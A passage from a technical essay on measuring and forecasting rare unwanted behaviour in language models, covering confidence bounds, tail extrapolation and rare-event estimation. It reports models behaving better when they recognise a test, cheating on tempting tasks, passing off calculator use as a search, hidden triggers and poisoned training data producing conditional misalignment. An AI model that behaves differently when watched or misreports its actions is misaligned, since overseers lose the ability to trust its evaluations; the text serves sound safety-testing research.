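This is smallest at $m = 1$, so it's better to use the budget on new inputs than on repeated answers to old ones. However, a test with one answer per input cannot distinguish a model that always leaks on 1% of inputs from a model that leaks 1% of the time on all of them. A developer who wants to limit a quantile of $p(x)$ therefore needs repeated answers.

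Evaluators should state whether they are counting prompts or answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a bad answer. The 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts that produce at least one bad answer in five samples is therefore 0.33% to 3.09%. But readers can't calculate the share of bad answers from the published numbers, which is the figure that matters to users because they receive answers.

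### Dividing the sample

A random sample of real traffic may contain hardly any near-misses, although they are where leakage is most likely. The solution is stratified sampling, in which the developer divides $D$ into groups called strata and samples each one separately. For a model that should write in capitals only on request, three strata would be natural: ordinary traffic, related topics such as typography and spelling, and near-misses such as a request for lowercase. If stratum $h$ makes up a share $w_h$ of real inputs and has an average leakage rate $p_h$, the rate for the whole is

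$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[p(x)\right] = \sum_h w_h\,p_h$$

The developer can then test as many near-misses as needed and still give them their proper weight in the total. If real near-misses are scarce, the developer can write more, using the prompt families of Dymkiewicz and colleagues as a model. These include negations of the instruction and prompts that share its keywords. However, the shares $w_h$ have to come from real traffic, and errors in them directly affect the total.

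### What zero failures can establish

Suppose that a developer samples $n$ answers and none shows the behaviour. The leakage rate may still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

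For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. Taking logarithms of both sides of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ then gives $np \approx -\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, the method will produce a bound below it at most 5% of the time.

A test might use 13 system prompts that don't request the behaviour, with 50 questions under each. If the model has no failures under one prompt, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate under that prompt is $1 - 0.05^{1/50}$, or 5.8%. A model that leaks in one answer out of 18 would still pass those 50 questions about 6% of the time. With no failures in all 650 answers, the bound on the overall leak rate is 0.46%, and a single failure would raise it to 0.73%.

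The 5.8% bound applies to one prompt considered alone. With 13 such bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can be almost half. For 95% confidence that all 13 hold together, the developer has to divide the allowed 5% chance of error by 13, which raises each bound to 10.5%.

The 0.46% figure also depends on the 13 prompts being equally common in real use. If the first prompt made up 90% of real use, only 50 of the 650 answers would be evidence about that 90%, and the overall bound would be about 5%.

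Independence is harder to judge. If the product will only ever run under these 13 prompts, new questions under each can be treated as independent draws. But if the prompts stand in for thousands that customers will write, they are themselves a small sample, and answers under the same prompt will tend to fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research for such clusters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

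where $m$ is now the number of answers in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m = 50$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the 650 answers are worth about 110 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2.7%. If all answers under a prompt always failed or passed together, they would be worth 13, for a bound of 21%. Kaur cautions that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the formula for the bound is only an approximation, and recommends a model that treats the correlation directly. Either way, more system prompts would help this developer more than more questions.

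### Combining the strata

A similar argument gives a bound for the weighted whole. If no stratum shows a failure, the rates that remain plausible are those for which this result had at least a 5% chance:

$$\prod_h (1-p_h)^{n_h} \ge 0.05$$

Since $-\ln(1-p)$ is never less than $p$, it follows that $\sum_h n_h p_h \le 3.0$, and therefore

$$\sum_h w_h\,p_h \;\le\; 3.0 \times \max_h \frac{w_h}{n_h}$$

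The bound therefore depends on the stratum with the fewest tests relative to its share of traffic. The table gives the results for 3,000 answers with no failures, where ordinary traffic makes up 95% of $D$, related topics 4.9% and near-misses 0.1%.

| Answers per stratum | Bound, ordinary traffic | Bound, related topics | Bound, near-misses | Bound, weighted whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,850, 147 and 3 (as in traffic) | 0.11% | 2.0% | 63% | 0.10% |
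| 2,000, 500 and 500 | 0.15% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 each | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.28% |

Sampling in proportion to traffic gives the best overall bound but almost no information about near-misses. The sampling plan in the middle row is probably the best choice for most developers, because it lowers the bound for near-misses from 63% to 0.6% and raises the overall bound only slightly.

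When there are failures, the developer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound for each stratum, which is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of so few failures. To combine three strata, the developer can allow each one a third of the 5% and add up the weighted bounds. If 200 of 1,000 near-misses leaked and the other two strata had no failures in 1,000 answers each, the combined bound would be 0.43%. That might satisfy a limit of 0.5%, but a report that gave only the combined bound would not show that the model leaked on one near-miss in five.

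### Mistakes by the judge

These calculations assume that the judge correctly recognises the behaviour. If a judge catches a share $s$ of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean answers (its false-positive rate), the share of answers it flags is

$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

When $p$ is zero, the judge still flags a share $f$ of answers. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate would flag, on average, five out of 1,000 answers from a model that never leaks and 5.9 from a model that leaks 0.1% of the time. A developer would need about 40,000 answers to tell the two models apart reliably, even if they knew the false-positive rate exactly.

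Solving the equation for the true rate gives $p = (q-f)/(s-f)$, but this correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $s$ and $f$. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 of 1,000 answers known to be clean, its false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.16% and 1.16%. That range is ten times as wide as the 0.1% leakage rate the developer wants to detect.

It's usually better to have people reread every answer the judge flags. Few answers are flagged when leakage is rare, and rereading them removes most false positives, but it doesn't recover leaks the judge missed. The flagged rate $q$ is at least $ps$, where $p$ is the leakage rate and $s$ is the judge's sensitivity, so dividing the upper bound on $q$ by $s$ gives an upper bound on $p$. If zero answers in 650 are flagged, a sensitivity of 60% raises the bound on leakage from 0.46% to 0.77%.

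To measure the judge's sensitivity, the developer needs answers known to show the behaviour. The intended context can supply many of these, because the model is trained to produce the behaviour there. However, leaked behaviour may be weaker than the behaviour seen there. A judge that recognises an answer entirely in capitals might miss one with a few capitalised phrases, so the test set should include weak examples too.

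Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect. They used the same graders before and after release, which makes the two sets of rates comparable. But a grader that missed half of all cases before release would also miss half afterwards, so a forecast could match the later measurement even though both were half the true rate.

### How much a clean test should change one's mind

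A confidence bound is valid at any sample size, but it may be far too high to be useful. Kaur calculates how often a model that does have a problem would show no failures in a test. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59.4% chance of showing none. Kaur's analysis concerns harmful answers, but the arithmetic is the same for leakage.

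| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a tenfold change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The last column answers a different question from the one before it. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable failure rate $p_1$ and an acceptable rate $p_0$ that is half as high. A clean test multiplies the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate by

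$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

If none of 520 prompts produces a leak, the likelihood ratio of a 0.1% leakage rate to a 0.05% rate is 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the unacceptable 0.1% rate only from 50% to about 44%.

The required change in the odds depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Kaur shows that if releasing a bad model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is bad start out even, a clean test should multiply those odds by 0.01 or less before release. This takes 915 prompts for a failure rate of 1% and 9,204 for a rate of 0.1%.

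Any limit on the number of prompts therefore implies a failure rate below which a clean test carries little evidence. If $\tau$ is the required factor, $N$ is the largest affordable number of prompts and $r = p_0/p_1$, that rate is approximately

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

A test of 100,000 prompts can halve the odds only for failure rates above about 1 in 72,000. This boundary depends partly on Kaur's choice of comparison. Comparing a leaky model with one that never leaks sets $r$ to zero and lowers the boundary to about 1 in 144,000, which is still too high for a failure that could be disastrous even if it occurred once in a million conversations. Estimating rates too low for the sample to measure requires further assumptions about how $p(x)$ varies. A guarantee for every input is harder still, and theorems on black-box testing limit what samples alone can prove.

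Kaur also objects to the opposite mistake of dismissing clean tests altogether. If the suspected failure rate is 1%, 520 prompts without a failure are strong evidence against it. Even one failure in 520 would favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, since a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times.

#### Telling good models from bad

How differently good and bad models respond to the test matters more than the number of prompts. Kaur replaces $p_1$ and $p_0$ with $q_1$ and $q_0$, the chances that one run of a testing procedure finds a failure in a bad model and in an acceptable one. A run might be a campaign in which an expert keeps adjusting the prompts. If such a campaign finds a failure in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, one campaign that finds none reduces the odds that the model is bad by a factor of nine. With random prompts and a failure rate of 0.1%, the same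 reduction would take about 4,400 clean answers.

But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both acceptable and unacceptable models, testers learn nothing from its failure about which kind they have. The success rate testers usually report is therefore not enough, because it leaves out how often the same procedure succeeds against acceptable models. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. Kaur also stresses that a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

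Estimating $q_1$ takes a positive control, a model known to have the problem, which is easy to get for leakage. The model that Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained with the same inoculation prompt on every example could serve as one, because it wrote in capitals under many prompts that didn't ask for them. If a test finds no leakage in that model, a clean result on a better model shouldn't reassure anyone.

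However, a campaign doesn't sample from $D$, so its failure to find leakage cannot establish an average rate over real inputs. That failure can be evidence against the model being bad, but a developer who has promised a rate below 0.1% still needs the random sample.

### When use changes after release

A test on one distribution gives no information about leakage on another unless the two are related. Kaur argues that a model might fail only on inputs that are almost absent from the test but very common in use, so it could pass the test and still fail nearly all the time in use. If no input is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the test, the average leakage in use is at most $k$ times the average in the test. But no such $k$ exists when users send inputs that could never have appeared in the test.

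Existing safety tests are worded very differently from ordinary user queries. Kaur compared the wording of two test sets of harmful requests with that of 9,089 real queries. The test prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but less than 0.06 to the real queries. The real queries represented ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the tests resemble actual attacks.

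A sample of past traffic is much closer to real use, but it still comes from users of an earlier product. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the simulation study, reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases and puts the method's lower limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues tried to measure how much of the error came from changes in use. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its predecessor's users and then messages from its own, keeping everything else the same. Misbehaviour rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Most of the worst errors instead arose because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the conditions of the real product. For example, the model sometimes used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, a habit called calculator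 hacking. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2.

A developer could leave room for such changes by requiring the test's upper bound to be well below the promised limit. A factor of 2.5 would turn a limit of 0.1% into a target of 0.04%. But this factor comes from releases a few months apart with similar users, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results after a major change in what a model can do. Leakage that depends on one phrase could grow much faster, because a popular joke containing the phrase could take it from almost no messages to thousands a day.

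A leakage claim therefore has to include measurements made after release. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to system prompts may explain some of this. They suggest sampling from the most recent traffic. For a leakage claim, it also makes sense to date the sample and repeat the test whenever the product gains a new feature or group of users.

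### When the model notices the test

Even a test with the right topics can be unrepresentative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Signs that an input is a test are part of $x$, so they can affect $p(x)$ like any other feature. The average is then measured over inputs that look like tests, which real users seldom send.

Models are often good at recognising tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, so testers also need to know how recognition affects the model's behaviour.

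Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, explicitly tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. If leakage followed the same pattern, an obvious test would make a model look better confined than it is.

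Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in a safety test than in comparable real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether a model heeded warnings it came across while working. Models that correctly guessed this aim succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, but those that thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions succeeded in 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick.

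Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the task was an evaluation had no significant effect. The success rate rose when they named the correct purpose and fell when they named a wrong one. So a developer cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that tests always make the model look better than it is. cheema (2026) makes a related complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's investigators linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but the company reported little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

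A model probably has little reason to act differently in a test when the habit is harmless, such as writing in capital letters. The risk that it will do so is greater for cheating or harmful advice, which it may predict that testers will penalise. A developer can run the same requests with and without an explicit statement that they are a test. A large difference in behaviour is a warning, but a small one is ambiguous, because the model may have treated both versions as tests.

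Models are less likely to recognise a test built from real conversations. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the records as evaluations, almost the same share as for real use. Realism is harder to achieve when the model works with tools, because the simulator has to invent what each tool returns. When another model was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the code files, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

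## Forecasting leakage at deployment volume

If a thousand test answers show no leakage, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the leakage rate at about 0.3%. A product that gives a billion answers could leak three million times and stay within that bound. Lowering the bound to one leak in a billion would take about three billion test answers without a leak, three times as many as the product gives.

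Counting failures ignores much of what a test can measure. Suppose two models each give a thousand clean answers. The first has an elicitation probability (the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour) below one in a trillion on every test prompt, while the second reaches one in 10,000 on its worst prompt. Both have a failure count of zero, although the second is much more likely to leak. Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast how a model will behave across far more prompts than anyone has tested.

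### Three risks to forecast

For a deployment of $n$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk, which is the largest $p(x_i)$, and two other quantities. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, so it counts only prompts that bring out the behaviour routinely. The aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each prompt once:

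$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - p(x_i)\big)$$

When the individual probabilities are small, the chance of at least one leak is close to $1 - e^{-\sum_i p(x_i)}$. It depends on the sum of those probabilities, so it is a distributional measure, while the worst-query risk is closer to the worst-case standard. The two can differ greatly. If $p(x)$ is one in a million for each of a million prompts, the worst-query risk is one in a million, but the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

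### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

The method starts by estimating $p(x)$ for each of $m$ test prompts. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, the model's token probabilities give $p(x)$ in a single run. For a broader behaviour, testers have to sample many answers to each prompt and count how many show it.

Each probability then becomes a score:

$$\psi(x) = -\ln\big(-\ln p(x)\big)$$

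A probability of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, and a probability of 0.9 has a score of 2.25. Scores have no upper limit, so extending a line through them never produces a probability above 1.

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

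They fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest test scores. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is then

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

and $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$ turns it back into a probability. That is the forecast of the worst-query risk.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three kinds of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel form partly by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so whether it fits a particular model has to be tested.

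In an invented example, a developer tests the French model on 999 prompts that don't ask for capitals. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in 100 million. The eight between them fall exactly on the line, though real scores would scatter around it. The developer estimates that 1 prompt in 1,000 exceeds the highest score and 1 in 100 exceeds the tenth highest. The score rises from −2.91 to −2.22 between those two points, a difference of $\ln 2$. Each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds the same amount to the highest score, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the probability.

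| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest $p(x)$ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.87 |

An ordinary test with one answer per prompt would find no leakage in this model more than 99.9% of the time. Yet the line implies that about one prompt in 5.4 million will produce capitals at least half the time. It also implies an average leakage rate of about one answer in 175,000, which gives a 43% chance of at least one leak in 100,000 answers. About 99% of that average comes from prompts rarer than one in a thousand, where the developer has no data and relies entirely on the line.

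The forecast is also sensitive to single prompts. If the highest of the ten elicitation probabilities had been 1 in 1,000 and the others had stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 32% instead of 10%.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get dangerous information out of four Claude models. For each of 19 chemical and biological topics, a language model wrote 100,000 questions. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these questions and compared them with the results on much larger samples. Forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 questions, made from samples of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes, the figure was 72%.

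They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, including the many low ones. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
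| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If a forecast of 0.1% were wrong by that much, the true value could be 0.002% or 5%, and few developers would make the same decision in both cases.

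Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

The experiment most like a leakage test varied the system prompt. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, power-seeking. On questions where no test prompt had raised that answer's probability above 50%, the line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, while the normal distribution's were off by 18. The line's advantage was therefore fairly small in the setting that matters most here.

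None of these forecasts covered more than three orders of magnitude, whereas forecasting from a thousand test prompts to a billion uses would cover six. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, but checking this directly would take billions of prompts.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The method needs accurate values of $p(x)$ for the riskiest test prompts, and these may be far too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues address this with importance sampling. They draw answers from a second model $q$ that shows the behaviour more often, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model $M$ was to give it:

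$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim q(x)}\left[\frac{M(o \mid x)}{q(o \mid x)}\,B(o)\right]$$

Suppose $M$ gives a certain answer in capitals with probability 0.00001 and $q$ gives it with probability 0.5. Each time $q$ produces that answer, it counts as 0.00002 of a failure, the ratio of the two probabilities. The average over many samples from $q$ therefore still approximates $M$'s failure rate, even though about half the samples show the behaviour.

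Angell and colleagues made $q$ by steering, changing a model's internal activations along a direction associated with some trait. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They mention prompting as another way to make $q$, which would suit a confined behaviour well because the developer already has a prompt that brings it out.

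They also found that harmless rewording can change $p(x)$ enormously. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 paraphrases. A leakage test that uses one wording per request could therefore miss most of the risk. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrases to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. However, the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and a random split would usually have put paraphrases of the same request in both.

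Steering needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to collect if it almost never happens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a copy of the model to produce the event, using a signal that rises as the copy gets closer to doing so. For events rarer than one in ten million, such as the appearance of particular tokens, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. They tested it down to probabilities of one in a billion, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

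With any importance sampling, $q$ may learn to produce the behaviour in one way and rarely in others. If the copy learned to write only fully capitalised answers, it would hardly ever produce one with a few capitalised phrases, and most estimates would be too low. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the copy for moving too far from the original. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes repeated small changes to sampled answers and favours those that score higher. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this approach never found the events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

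These methods estimate $p(x)$ for a prompt that the tester already has. They make the scores in a forecast more accurate, but they add no new prompts to the sample.

### When the tail doesn't continue

The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the line through the highest test scores continues to the rarest prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model, which would break the first assumption. A sharp trigger breaks the second assumption even when the first holds.

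The model in the earlier example always writes in capitals after one odd phrase, which appears in one prompt in ten million. A sample of 999 prompts will almost certainly miss the phrase, so the ten highest scores all come from other prompts, and the line describes only those prompts. The forecast for 30 million prompts could then be near zero, even though the phrase would probably appear among them and make the true worst-query risk 1.

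Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this problem mathematically. They show that the forecast error for the highest score has three main parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx \text{noise} + \text{curvature} - \text{missing kinds}$$

The noise comes from the random positions of the highest test scores. With ten scores ranked in the usual way, the noise tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues' method overestimated more often than it underestimated. Curvature, the tail's departure from a straight line, can make the forecast too high or too low. The last term appears when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

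Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts were too low on real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from the WildChat collection and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, they extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude, from 250 prompts to the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

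Differences in the prompts probably partly explain the contrast with the earlier results. Jones and colleagues' questions on each topic came from one model following one set of instructions, so they may have been much more alike than messages from thousands of strangers. Prompts outside an intended context are likely to be at least as varied as those in WildChat. A developer can reduce the problem by fitting a separate line to each stratum, so that near-misses aren't lost among ordinary traffic, but this helps only with the kinds of prompt that somebody thought to include.

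#### Training a model to be predictable

If common prompts carry no information about rare ones, a better forecaster won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

One experiment tested this method on a model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Training with this method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for training that only tried to make leaks less likely. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error about 3-fold.

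A model can also become more predictable by becoming more likely to leak. In an early run without safeguards, the forecasts improved but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk. The training set still has to contain the rare kind of prompt, and a trigger that nobody knows about would be missing from it for the same reason it was missing from the test.

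#### Climbing towards the tail

Another option is to approach the rare prompts in steps and measure the probability of each step. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) does this with prompts built from random numbers. The method keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four steps, answers extreme enough to pass the last step have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needs only the model's answers, in some cases as few as 200. The paper uses it to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers.

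This method works when severity rises gradually, as answer length does and as leakage might if a misspelled trigger still partly works. But if only the exact phrase has any effect, no prompt produces a partial effect for the method to build on. Eshra and colleagues also used prompts that are strings of tokens few users would write, and their estimates varied considerably with the model used to construct the prompts. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

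### Looking inside the model

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, began a different line of work in 2024. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that any method that has to find a failing input will miss failures that are too hard to find. It proposes estimating their probability from the model's internal structure instead. Suppose that a catastrophic answer requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and that each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of all 20 being active together is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which can be calculated without ever observing the failure. More generally, the idea is to describe the distribution of activations in the first layer, work out what it becomes in the next, and continue to the output.

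Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for a simple version of this forecasting problem. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on random inputs, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens whose true probability, measured on about 4.3 billion inputs, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

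Their main method based on model internals splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Each first part can then be combined with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into over four billion artificial ones. This method beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling over inputs, which searches for prompts that produce the token. The Alignment Research Center likewise reported that its approach had not yet surpassed importance sampling.

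Wu and Hilton continue because search is hopeless in some cases. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but it's easy to estimate how often that code appears by treating the output as random. A trigger could be hidden in the same way, and analysing the model's internals might then reveal that it exists even if no search could find it.

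#### Choosing how to score an estimate

Comparing these methods requires a decision about how bad each kind of error is. Wu and Hilton score an estimate $\hat r$ of a true probability $r$ by

$$\frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Methods that search for inputs often give an estimate of zero, because they report zero when they find none. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, using true probabilities that a developer would never have in practice.

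Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this with

$$\int_r^{\hat r} \frac{t - r}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for a zero estimate finite, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. The two penalties are about equal at $\alpha = 1.5$, and the penalty for underestimates is larger above that. The score is proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting an honest estimate.

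The choice of $\alpha$ changed which method performed best. Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in steps, as Eshra and colleagues' does, but moves through the model's activations instead of its prompts. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it was the best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With $\alpha = 2$, Wu and Hilton's method based on internals did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about leaked passwords should probably prefer Wu and Hilton's method, while one worried about stray capitals could reasonably choose Parulekar and Liu's. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, because they depend on an approximate model of the activations.

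#### How far a low estimate reaches

To catch a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution $D$ wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. In principle, this would connect the two standards. Since $D(x)\,p(x)$ is one term of the average, it can't exceed the whole, and so

$$p(x) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[p(x')\right]}{D(x)}$$

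A small enough average would therefore guarantee a low $p(x)$ for every input. But if $D$ is spread evenly over the $10^{5000}$ possible thousand-token inputs, the average must be below $10^{-5002}$ to guarantee that $p(x)$ never exceeds 1%. Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, and Yang and colleagues checked their estimates on events with probabilities down to about $10^{-9}$.

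## Searching for inputs that break the confinement

Samples and forecasts reveal leakage only on the kinds of input that the testers included. Dubiński and colleagues found leakage that standard tests missed when they studied emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated questions. They tried three common remedies: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and using inoculation prompts. The treated models did well on the standard test questions but gave harmful answers again when the questions resembled the training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

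### Clean scores on standard questions

In the simplest experiment, the training data consisted of recipes. Every recipe with fish or seafood contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves, and every other recipe was safe. The poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on this mixture, the researchers asked it eight open questions that didn't request recipes. Each had a generic version and one that mentioned fish or the sea, and they sampled 100 answers to each. They highlight three of the pairs:

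| Subject of the question | Harmful answers, generic version | Sea-related version | Harmful answers, sea-related version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | In the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| A dinner party with historical figures | 0% | A seafood dinner party | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | A fishing trip | 8.7% |

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. A rate of 1.4% may reflect only a few bad answers, but the gap appeared for most of the eight questions and when the poisoned share was 10% or 30%. The separation was weaker in GPT-4.1, which gave some harmful answers to generic questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

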